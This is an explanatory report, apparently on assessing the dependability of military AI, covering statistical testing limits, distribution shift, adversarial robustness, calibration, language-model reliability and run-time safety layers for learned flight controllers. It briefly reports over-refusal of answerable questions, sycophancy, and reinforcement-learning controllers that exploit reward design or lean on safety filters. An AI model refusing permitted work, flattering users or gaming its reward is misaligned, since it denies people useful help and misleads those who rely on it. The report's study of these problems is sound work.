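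Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests possible. The doubts were now whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether the procedure for marking answers right or wrong could itself be wrong. They also objected to readers' claims that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

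### Prior evidence

Assessors usually know something about the drone before they test it. They may know that engineers have checked its simple safety monitor line by line, or that similar drones have flown well for years. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge, expressed as a prior, with test results. But the prior normally has to give a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has good grounds for choosing all of those probabilities. When the data contain few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result.

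Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what the evidence justifies, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate meets the engineers' target. Many different priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. For a test without failures and a target far below the claimed rate $p$, the number of trials needed for 95% confidence is roughly

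$$n \approx \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the assessor's confidence before testing. With $\theta$ at 90%, the logarithm is about 0.75, so the assessor needs a quarter of the trials that the $3/n$ rule demands. With $\theta$ at 10%, it is about 5.1, and the assessor needs considerably more. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the claim that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers, with an engineering target a hundred times safer than that. Strong prior confidence reduced the 275 million miles to 69 million, and weak confidence raised them to 476 million.

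The 90% therefore needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a developer whose method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects. An observer with no other information should put the chance of success in the next project at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But a "success" here is a system known to have met the very low target, and it is hard to think of a maker of military AI that has built eight such systems. The simple safety monitor is a more promising source of the 90%, because engineers can verify it by conventional means.

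The method is also strict once failures have occurred. With 43 deaths on record, it would take about 79 billion miles of driving to support the claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion by the classical calculation.

Making a system safer by improving its performance is difficult because each improvement produces a new version that nobody has tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires reliability tests to use the same version of the software that the claim is about. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing a new version needs, given an older version's record. If version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% confident that version B is no worse, B needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, B needs 170 million, which is more than A did. Similarly, when engineers retrain the fighter's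 detector overnight to find camouflaged missile batteries, its old record helps only as far as someone has good reason to believe that the retraining did no damage.

Failure records also need to distinguish false alarms from missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad found that logs without this distinction can make an assessor too confident, even with conservative methods. In one of their cases, the assessor's limited knowledge allows for a good monitor that misses some hazards but never raises a false alarm. A recorded false alarm rules that monitor out and, in the worst case, leaves only bad ones. Confidence then falls to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the good monitor remains possible and confidence recovers, so the assessor with less information ends up more confident. The drop to zero is an extreme result that disappears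 if there is evidence that even good monitors sometimes fail in both ways.

Often nobody knows which kind of error occurred. If a drone turns away from a light aircraft and nothing happens, the turn may have prevented a collision or it may have been unnecessary. An investigator has to reconstruct what would have happened if the drone had not turned.

### When a gain reduces harm

If a new version fails less often in every kind of critical situation, and its owners use it exactly as they used the old one, expected harm must fall. PER-04 is correct under those conditions. Better performance can reduce harm further if the system detects trouble early enough to prevent a critical situation, because $s$ then falls along with $p$.

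When other things change, the upgrade reduces expected harm only if

$$\frac{M_2}{M_1} \times \frac{s_2}{s_1} \times \frac{p_2}{p_1} \times \frac{h_2}{h_1} < 1$$

where 1 marks the old version and 2 the new. The changes can be modest and still add up. For the drone fleet, $p_2/p_1$ is 0.4. If the owners fly 50% more missions, over routes with 40% more critical situations, with a heavier drone that does 20% more damage when it crashes, the product is 1.008. The whole safety gain is gone, though none of these decisions looks reckless.

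Probability theory can't supply any of the four ratios. Assessors need trials to measure how $p$ changes, including in conditions unlike the training data, and operational records to measure how much more often and more boldly armed forces use a better system. The trials have to be large. If the upgraded drone fails in 4 of 100 staged situations, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 1% to 10%. If the old rate was exactly 10%, the break-even growth in missions could be anywhere from ninefold to none.

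## Tests of accuracy under unfamiliar conditions

Researchers cannot stage enough emergencies to measure how often a model fails in them, so they test models on unfamiliar data instead. They train many models on one set of data and score them on new examples of the same kind, then on data that differ in some respect, such as photographs from another place or a later year. If the models that do best on the first test also do best on the second, a buyer can take the score on the first test as a guide to performance in unfamiliar conditions. This substitute is imperfect because a critical situation may be dangerous without looking unusual, and most unusual images are harmless.

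### Scores that rise together

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison for more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to much older statistical methods. On many kinds of data, a model's accuracy on the familiar test predicted its accuracy on the shifted one almost exactly. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line explains, and 1 is a perfect fit.

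| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in ten classes | New photographs gathered in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Small photographs in ten classes | Photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | New photographs gathered in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, in the region with the worst score | 162 | 0.984 |
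| Wildlife photographs, models with earlier training on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models without earlier training | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite test resembles military reconnaissance very closely, more so than the other tests. But its unfamiliar conditions came from changes in time and place, and an enemy who hides or disguises a target creates a different kind of change.

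The lines also show a gap between accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Miller and colleagues plot accuracy on a probit scale, which converts percentages into distances along a bell curve and so spreads out the values near 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that the line lies 0.8 units below equal accuracy on this scale. A model with 95% accuracy in familiar conditions then has 80% in unfamiliar ones, and a model with 98% has about 90%. The better model makes roughly half as many errors in unfamiliar conditions. But anyone who relies on its error rate in familiar conditions will underestimate its error rate in unfamiliar ones by a factor of about five, compared with four for the other model.

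Miller and colleagues found that longer training, more data of the same kind and different model sizes generally kept models on the same line relating accuracy in familiar conditions to accuracy in unfamiliar ones. Ordinary progress therefore raised accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, as PER-04 would predict, but didn't close the gap between the two.

One medical dataset was a clear exception. Models trained to find tumours in tissue images were tested on images from a new hospital, which used different stains and equipment. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new one.

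### Shortcuts

A model can learn any pattern that helps it on the training data, including patterns that have nothing to do with the object. Suppose a drone's software has to tell missile launchers from lorries, and nearly all the launchers in the training pictures stand on sand. A model that relies on the vehicle's shape is right 90% of the time everywhere. A model that relies on the background is right 97% of the time in the training region, but only 40% of the time after the army moves to farmland. An ordinary test, using pictures from the training region, would therefore favour the model that is much less accurate where the army now needs it.

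Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that such reversals also happen with real data. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, or familiar and shifted.) Using the hospital images again, they took ten ready-made networks and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. They also used a method that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features. Among models built on the same network, accuracy at the new hospital often rose at first along with accuracy on familiar data, then fell while accuracy on familiar data kept improving. They found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

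Their mathematical account is simple. Let $y$ be the right answer and let the shortcut be a clue

$$x = y + \alpha\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of it there is. If $\alpha$ is small in the training data, the clue is excellent and the model gives it a large weight. If $\alpha$ is much larger in the new conditions, the same weight fills the model's answers with noise. Adding the clue then lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on shifted data.

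Earlier studies could easily have missed this reversal, which disappeared from the graph when Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes of training and plotted them together. Developers who keep the version that scores best under familiar conditions may likewise discard the one that would have done best under unfamiliar ones.

These results don't overturn those of Miller and colleagues. Teney and colleagues expect the two scores to rise together when the shift is mild and to separate or reverse as it grows, because a larger shift makes more of the learned clues misleading. They admit that they can't easily estimate how often reversals occur. They also doubt that more data alone will prevent them, and a million extra pictures of launchers on sand would not remove the shortcut. However, models with extra knowledge about the task beat the best results of Teney and colleagues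 on both familiar and shifted hospital images, so raising one score doesn't require lowering the other.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that errors in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also be enough to turn the relation negative. Images that analysts label in a hurry during a war could well have both. For systems that combine several sensors, *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that models with higher accuracy on clean inputs tended to stay ahead when the inputs were imperfect, but several of the best lost accuracy faster as the inputs got worse. A drone with a slightly dirty lens would probably benefit from the more accurate model, but that is less certain if it has lost half its sensors.

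### Manipulated inputs

An enemy can look for the change to a model's input that does the most damage. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain why training a model to withstand such changes can reduce its accuracy on unaltered inputs. In their mathematical example, a model chooses between two answers using one clue that is right 95% of the time and many others that are each barely better than chance.

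Suppose there are 10,000 faint clues. Each points towards the right answer by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points the right way 99.9% of the time, and a model trained for accuracy will rely on it. An attacker who shifts every faint clue by 0.06, which is tiny compared with the normal variation, makes the average point the wrong way just as often. The strong clue is either 1 or −1, so the same shift can't reverse it.

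If the strong clue is right with probability $p$, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a model with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

If the strong clue is right 95% of the time ($p$ = 95%), a model that is 99% accurate in normal conditions can be at most 19% accurate under adversarial attack. A model that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Many users in a war would gladly give up four points of normal accuracy for that reliability.

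More data can't remove the trade-off in this example, because it comes from the clues themselves. Real images may contain better clues, so the proof doesn't show that every task has such a trade-off. But Tsipras and colleagues also experimented with real images, using adversarial training, in which the developer searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains the model on the altered version. With few images, this sometimes raised ordinary accuracy. As the number of images grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy.

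Later overviews still report this loss of accuracy. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) describes the same pattern, with a possible gain for small training sets and a likely loss for large ones, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) calls a trade-off between robustness and accuracy typical. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the trade-off to shortcuts and proposes that models learn the causes of the right answer instead. This is a good aim in the missile launcher case, where the model would learn the vehicle's shape. But a model without the shortcut would still score seven points lower on the ordinary test, so the proposal mostly changes which accuracy the developer tries to maximise.

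Image models with higher ordinary accuracy can also do better on difficult natural photographs but worse under deliberate attack. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared 63 image models whose developers had trained them to resist attacks. They used rank correlation, which is 100% when two tests put the models in the same order and −100% when the order is reversed. Ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on natural photographs that are hard for models, but −41.8% with resistance to an attack that slightly alters the pixels. The negative correlation may arise because heavier training against attacks raises resistance but lowers ordinary accuracy. In the European Defence Agency's terms, higher ordinary accuracy was good evidence that a model could handle some accidental hazards but, if anything, a sign of lower survivability.

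### Confidence in wrong answers

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with low confidence, because a person or a safety monitor can then step in. Suppose two programs each name the type of aircraft correctly in 80 of 100 sightings. The first gives 80% confidence every time. The second gives 98% confidence for 50 sightings and gets 49 right, and gives 62% for the other 50 and gets 31 right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But a pilot who checks the second program's 50 low-confidence answers will find 19 of its 20 mistakes, while the first program's confidence figures give the pilot no reason to check one sighting rather than another. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination.

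Newer models have improved more in calibration than in discrimination. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that language models adapted for chat had a calibration error 11.5% higher on average than the raw models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026. The models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, and rated their own confidence after each task. Calibration was noticeably better in the recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer service, but not on open-ended tasks involving web searches and files, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Both qualities also declined somewhat on the harder open-ended tasks, where users most need a warning.

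The choice of measure can create a false impression of progress. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a program's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A program that always gives 80% and is right 80% of the time is well calibrated and scores 0.16. Another that always gives 99% and is right 95% of the time is overconfident, but it scores about 0.05 because it makes fewer mistakes. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and good Brier scores across language models, but only 20.1% when they measured calibration error alone. A supplier could therefore present a more accurate model as better calibrated without having improved its calibration.

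### Avoided questions and wrong answers

A language model can also decline to answer. Most tests don't count these refusals separately, but Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) did in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023, drawn from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM project. They gave the models five kinds of task, including additions, anagrams and science questions, and phrased each task in 15 ways.

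Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers and far fewer evasive or unusable ones, but they often gave plausible wrong answers instead. In a hypothetical case, an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and avoids the other 50. Its successor answers 70 correctly and 25 wrongly, and avoids 5, so it is much more accurate but gives two and a half times as many wrong answers. This increases the risk because a staff officer may act on a plausible wrong answer but will look elsewhere if the model gives none.

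Zhou and colleagues also found that the models made mistakes on questions that people consider easy. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could see were hard. Users could therefore safely rely on either the model or the checker for only a few questions. However, most of the checkers were not experts, and the study left out models with more elaborate reasoning methods or external tools.

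Outside researchers received the study well. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid told Science Media Centre Spain that it challenged the assumption that larger and better-tuned models always improve. Zhou and colleagues later published dozens more examples of the same faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, so the examples show that the faults persisted but not how common they were.

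*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed or corrected faulty questions in common tests. Model errors then fell considerably on most of these tests, often by more than half. In one test, about 75% of the supposed errors were on badly written or wrongly marked questions. On the corrected tests, more capable models were generally more reliable, and some made no mistakes on a few of them. This weakens the case that models keep making mistakes on easy questions however capable they become, but it doesn't settle whether a model avoids questions it can't answer.

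More recent results suggest that avoidance depends heavily on how developers train a model. In *Know2Guess* (2026), a test of small open models, Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined. Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size, declined all of them but also refused 36% of the questions it should have answered. The slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and refused fewer than 6% of those it should have answered, which shows that a cautious model can still be useful. The three models differ far more in avoidance than in size.

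Small changes in wording can still cause language models to make mistakes. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared models' ordinary scores with a stricter score that required them to handle subtle variations of each instruction. Newer models and larger models generally did better. But even GPT-5, the most reliable model in the test, scored 18.3% lower on the stricter measure, and the weakest model scored 61.8% lower.

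Chakrabarti (2026) reports in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that larger models started their answers with better knowledge, but their later statements deteriorated faster than those of smaller models. One invented fact tended to lead to another. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, so it needs independent confirmation before an assessor gives it much weight.

### Repeated runs

A commander needs a system that works today if it worked yesterday, but most tests run each task only once. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, they define its consistency on that task as

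$$(2p-1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs on every task has a consistency of 0.64. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same accuracy but a consistency of 1. The second agent is easier to use safely because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

Rabanser and colleagues also gave the agents reworded instructions and faulty tools. They combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence ratings into one reliability score, which improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on the open-ended ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.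 This could cause serious problems in a headquarters, where several officers may phrase the same order differently.

Safety results were better, with the most recent models breaking far fewer rules in the customer-service test. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the combined score because an average can hide a rare disaster, just as overall accuracy can hide errors in critical cases.

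Their customer-service test had only 26 tasks, another language model judged the violations, and neither set of tasks resembled a military mission. The combined score also uses the Brier score, which tends to reward accuracy, so part of even the small improvement may come from capability. *Beyond accuracy*, an independent study of twelve language models as tools for medical assessment, had a similar result. Several models were flawless on some runs and failed completely on others, so a flawless run alone would have placed them among the best.

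### Safety scores that follow capability

A buyer might hope to avoid these problems by asking for safety scores as well as accuracy. Ren and colleagues examined whether such scores add information that accuracy doesn't provide. They gave each of a few dozen language models a single capability score based on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation among models as possible. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety test, with every safety test scored so that higher meant safer.

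| Safety test | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts meant to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaves less harmfully in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
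| WMDP, biological section | lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Scores on about half of the safety tests largely tracked capability, so a developer could raise them just by building a bigger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress in safety.

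The gains are still useful despite the high correlations, because a model that avoids more misconceptions gives better advice, whatever the reason for the improvement. But the models that recognised moral considerations best also tended to behave worse in the adventure games, so an assessor can't infer how a model will behave from what it knows. The sycophancy result is a particular problem for a military decision aid, because a commander who has misjudged a situation needs to hear a different opinion.

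These correlations describe models from 2024 or earlier, and they can change when developers change their training methods. The lower rate of violations among recent agents may be an example. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the correlations regularly and publishing the correlation alongside every new safety test. Assessors could then spend less effort on qualities that usually improve with capability and test the others separately in each new version.

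## Learned flight controllers and separate safety layers

A flight controller acts many times a second, and each action changes the conditions for the next one. This makes its mistakes harder to catch than those of an image classifier or a language model, where a person can decide what to do with the answer. But researchers can measure a flight controller's performance and safety in the same simulated flight.

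### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the software observes the state of the aircraft, such as its position, speed and attitude, then chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. At first its choices are mostly random. The training algorithm then makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them, while still trying some unfamiliar actions in case they work better. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Developers do nearly all of this training in simulators, because the early mistakes would destroy real aircraft.

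Training improves only what the reward measures. If a drone controller loses a point for each second of flight but none for crashing, it gets the best score by crashing immediately. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) guarded against this in a simulated balancing task by adding a constant to the reward at every step, so that a controller scored higher by keeping the run going.

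A penalty for crashing helps, but training will still favour a risky manoeuvre if its expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a drone earns one point for each second it saves and loses 100 points for a crash. If a narrow pass beside a tower saves 20 seconds with a 5% chance of collision, it gains 20 points and loses 5 on average, so training will favour it, and the drone will crash on one such pass in twenty. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the expected loss is 50 and the drone will take the detour, but it will still take any pass that saves 20 seconds with a 1% chance of collision.

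### The AlphaDogfight trials

In 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight trials, in which eight teams entered software agents for simulated one-on-one dogfights between F-16 fighters. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that came second, which also beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

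The simulator rewarded damage to the opponent. An agent did damage whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a rate per second of

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

for distances $d$ between 500 and 3,000 feet. A shot from 500 feet therefore did two and a half times as much damage as one from 2,000 feet. A fighter lost if its health ran out or it flew below 1,000 feet. The rules, as Pope and colleagues describe them, included no penalty for passing too close to the other aircraft.

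The agent switched between three policies. One learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. The other two earned points for aiming at the opponent from any direction, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Two jets flying straight at each other at 400 knots each are about 0.4 seconds from a collision when they are 500 feet apart, the distance at which the guns do the most damage. A head-on attack can win in a simulator, but in the air it would put both crews at risk. The developers penalised flying too low. They also penalised the pursuit policy for getting too close, but only to stop it from overshooting its target. The 5–0 result is therefore good evidence that the agent was skilled under these rules, but very weak evidence that it would fly safely.

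Two problems during development also matter for safety. The first was that a combination of safe controllers is not necessarily safe. Each of the three policies had learned to stay above the minimum altitude, but the developers still had to penalise low flying when they trained the software that switched between them, because some sequences of switches could bring the aircraft too low. The second was that the agent behaved differently on different graphics processors. The same network and inputs gave outputs that differed by around a millionth, probably because of rounding. At 50 commands a second, these differences added up and turned some wins into losses. The developers solved this by training with truncated numbers, but a tester who had used only one type of processor might never have noticed the problem.

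The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, which a real fighter has to estimate from noisy sensor data.

### Limits on average danger

Engineers often don't know how large a penalty should be. In constrained training they set a limit on danger instead, and the algorithm finds the penalty. If $R$ is the total reward in a flight and $C$ the total safety cost, such as the seconds spent within 300 metres of another aircraft, training looks for the policy that solves

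$$\max\; E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] \le d$$

where $E$ stands for the average over many flights and $d$ is the limit. The usual method is to maximise

$$E[R] - \lambda\,(E[C] - d)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a violation. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the average number of violations is above the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, when the average is below the limit. Engineers no longer have to guess whether to deduct 100 points or 1,000 for a crash.

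A limit on the average does not protect every flight. If drones may spend an average of two seconds per flight too close to other aircraft, 98 perfect flights and two with 100 seconds each will meet the limit. The problem is worse in rare situations, where a drone can fail every time and still meet the limit. Suppose the limit is one collision per 1,000 flights, and gliders appear on one flight in 2,000. A drone that hits every glider but nothing else has only half the allowed collisions, so enforcing the limit during training would not correct the fault. Engineers can instead limit the average over the worst 1% of flights, but they then need enough bad flights in the simulator to estimate that average. Both limits apply only to the conditions in which the drone trained.

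### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance checks every command during flight. According to *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), keeping this safety filter separate from the main controller lets designers isolate the unverified parts of a system.

The filter needs a safe set, the collection of states from which the aircraft can still avoid an accident. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the idea with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer in the safe set because it can't stop in time. For a drone that flies towards a bridge pier at speed $v$, has a distance $D$ left and can brake at a rate $a$, the safe set contains the states in which

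$$v^2 \le 2aD$$

A drone that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. In the simplest design, the filter repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It reads the drone's state and the command that the learned controller wants to give.
2. It predicts the state that would follow from this command.
3. It checks whether the predicted state is in the safe set.
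4. If so, it lets the command through. If not, it substitutes a command from a simple backup controller, such as full braking.
5. It returns control to the learned controller once the danger is over.

When no formula for the safe set is available, the filter can simulate the backup manoeuvre and check whether it would work. In the balancing task, Hamilton and colleagues simulated up to 100 steps of the backup before accepting a command. The manoeuvre has to end somewhere safe, so a quadcopter can finish by hovering, while an aeroplane, which can't stop, may finish by circling through clear air.

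If the filter returns control to the learned controller as soon as the state is safe again, the controller may immediately repeat its mistake, and rapid switching can wear out the actuators. Other designs keep control until a separate condition is met. For example, when Auto GCAS pulls a fighter out of a dive, it holds the manoeuvre until the path is clear.

A gentler kind of filter changes the command as little as possible. If $h$ is the remaining safety margin, it chooses the command closest to the original one that satisfies

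$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a number that the engineers choose. For a slow robot that can change speed almost instantly, the margin can simply be its distance from a wall. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 per second, the robot may approach at 10 metres per second from 100 metres away, but only at 2 metres per second from 20 metres. A larger $\alpha$ lets it go faster but makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly.

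### Where to put the boundary

The drone at the bridge doesn't know its exact distance from the pier. Suppose it is flying at 20 metres per second, its distance readings have a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the filter brakes when the reading is 40 metres. The drone will hit the pier about half the time. If the filter brakes at 49 metres, three standard deviations earlier, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But the wider buffer also slows down a drone that needs to take close photographs:

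| Standard deviation of the readings | Buffer | Highest speed allowed 20 metres from the pier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 14.1 m/s |
| 1 m | 3 m | 13.0 m/s |
| 3 m | 9 m | 10.5 m/s |

A better sensor lets an aircraft fly faster at the same risk, so higher performance does relax the trade-off between speed and safety in this case. With a given sensor, someone still has to choose between the two when they set the buffer.

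Where to put the boundary depends on how much harm a needless intervention does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors can reopen for no reason without much harm, since people can take the stairs. On a fighter, an unnecessary manoeuvre can ruin the mission, and repeated false alarms make pilots lose confidence in the system. Engineers therefore tend to put the boundary close to the danger, which leaves less room for error in the filter's predictions.

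### Training with and without the layer

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers in simulation to test how using a safety layer during training affects them. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft's speed limit fell as it approached its target. Some controllers trained with a safety layer and some without, and some lost points for breaking the limit or for making the layer intervene.

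The table gives results for one training algorithm on two-dimensional docking. The safety layer was a formula-based filter that switched to a backup controller, and the researchers turned it off for these final tests.

| Training | Successful dockings | Violations per run | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 47% | 132 | 261 |
| No layer, penalty | 68% | 1.1 | 759 |
| Layer, no penalty | 83% | 155 | 230 |
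| Layer and penalty | 89% | 1.2 | 703 |

The penalty almost eliminated violations and raised the success rate, but the runs took about three times as long. The average lengths include failed runs, which makes the first two rows hard to compare, but the last two have similar success rates and show the same difference. Whether greater safety reduced performance here depends on whether performance means docking successfully or docking quickly.

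Training with the layer but without a penalty raised the success rate but did not teach the controllers to obey the speed limit. When the researchers left the layer on, it intervened 242 times in an average run of 349 steps. These controllers docked in 85% of runs and took about half as long as the ones that had learned to fly cautiously. In a sense, a safety layer is meant to let the controller fly as fast as the limit allows. But these controllers relied heavily on the layer to stay within the limit, so a fault in it would matter far more.

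Hamilton and colleagues concluded that controllers sometimes come to depend on the safety layer. In two-dimensional docking with a layer that simulated its backup manoeuvre, controllers trained without a penalty for interventions succeeded in 92% of runs with the layer on and 34% with it off. Adding the penalty reduced the dependence but didn't prevent it, with success rates of 73% with the layer on and 46% with it off. In three-dimensional docking, controllers trained with the same penalty did about equally well with the layer on or off. So did pendulum controllers that had trained with the layer, with or without the penalty. But pendulum controllers that had learned from the layer's corrected commands as if the commands were their own did much worse without it. They kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the layer on and for about 65 on average with it off. Within a single set-up,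 chance differences at the start of training could decide whether a controller became dependent, so an assessor has to test each finished controller with the layer on and off.

The most reliable method overall in the study was penalizing violations during training, without a separate safety layer, though this allows accidents during training. With a second training algorithm, the penalties also reduced violations, but the spacecraft almost never docked under any safety method, so the resulting controllers were not useful.

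In *Learning When to Act* (2026), researchers wanted controllers that could go longer between commands. Removing the safety layer and its penalty made the controllers worse. On a simulated quadcopter, the interval between commands fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, and one measure of the quadcopter's deviation from the desired state tripled. Because the researchers removed the layer and the penalty together, the experiment doesn't show which of the two had helped.

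Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier comparisons of safety methods and found that some had given the safe methods easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this. Their own experiments used ten random starting points for each set-up, but were simulations of fairly simple tasks.

### The X-62A flights

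In December 2022, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which also included the AlphaDogfight trials, moved from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first AI-controlled flights of the X-62A, or VISTA, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. The flights took place over several days at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

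DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The tests started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 then flew nose-to-nose engagements and came as close as 2,000 feet. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an agent at that distance would have done only 40% of the maximum damage.

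Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between agents. They never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The team also wrote safety algorithms for the AI, added fail-safes, and sometimes changed the flight-control software within a day. Breaking Defense (2024) cites DARPA's claim, made in a video, that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

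This is an impressive record for experimental software, but it's short. If the 21 flights had been independent tests of one system, they would be consistent with pilots needing to take over on up to 13% of flights. But the team kept changing the software and tried several agents. The lack of takeovers is therefore good evidence that the whole arrangement worked, including the pilots, the fail-safes and the gradual increase in difficulty, but weaker evidence about any single agent.

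The flights also can't show whether the agents that fought better were safer. Officials told Defense News that the flights were meant to demonstrate safe testing, and declined to say how often the AI had won. DARPA's *ACE* page dates the in-air demonstrations to 2023 and 2024.

The Air Force wants to use what it learns for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It expects to field more than a thousand within a decade, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. These drones will have no pilots on board to take over, so they will depend more on automatic safety layers.

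### Whether a layer removes the trade-off

Hobbs and colleagues claim that run-time assurance lets a designer "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety". They argue that the run-time assurance layer enforces the safety limits whatever the main controller does, so developers can make the controller faster or more complex without verifying the layer again. This would greatly help armed forces that change software from one day to the next, because the evidence for the layer would still be valid. The European Defence Agency recommends that EU defence organisations and member states manage a transition to more run-time assurance.

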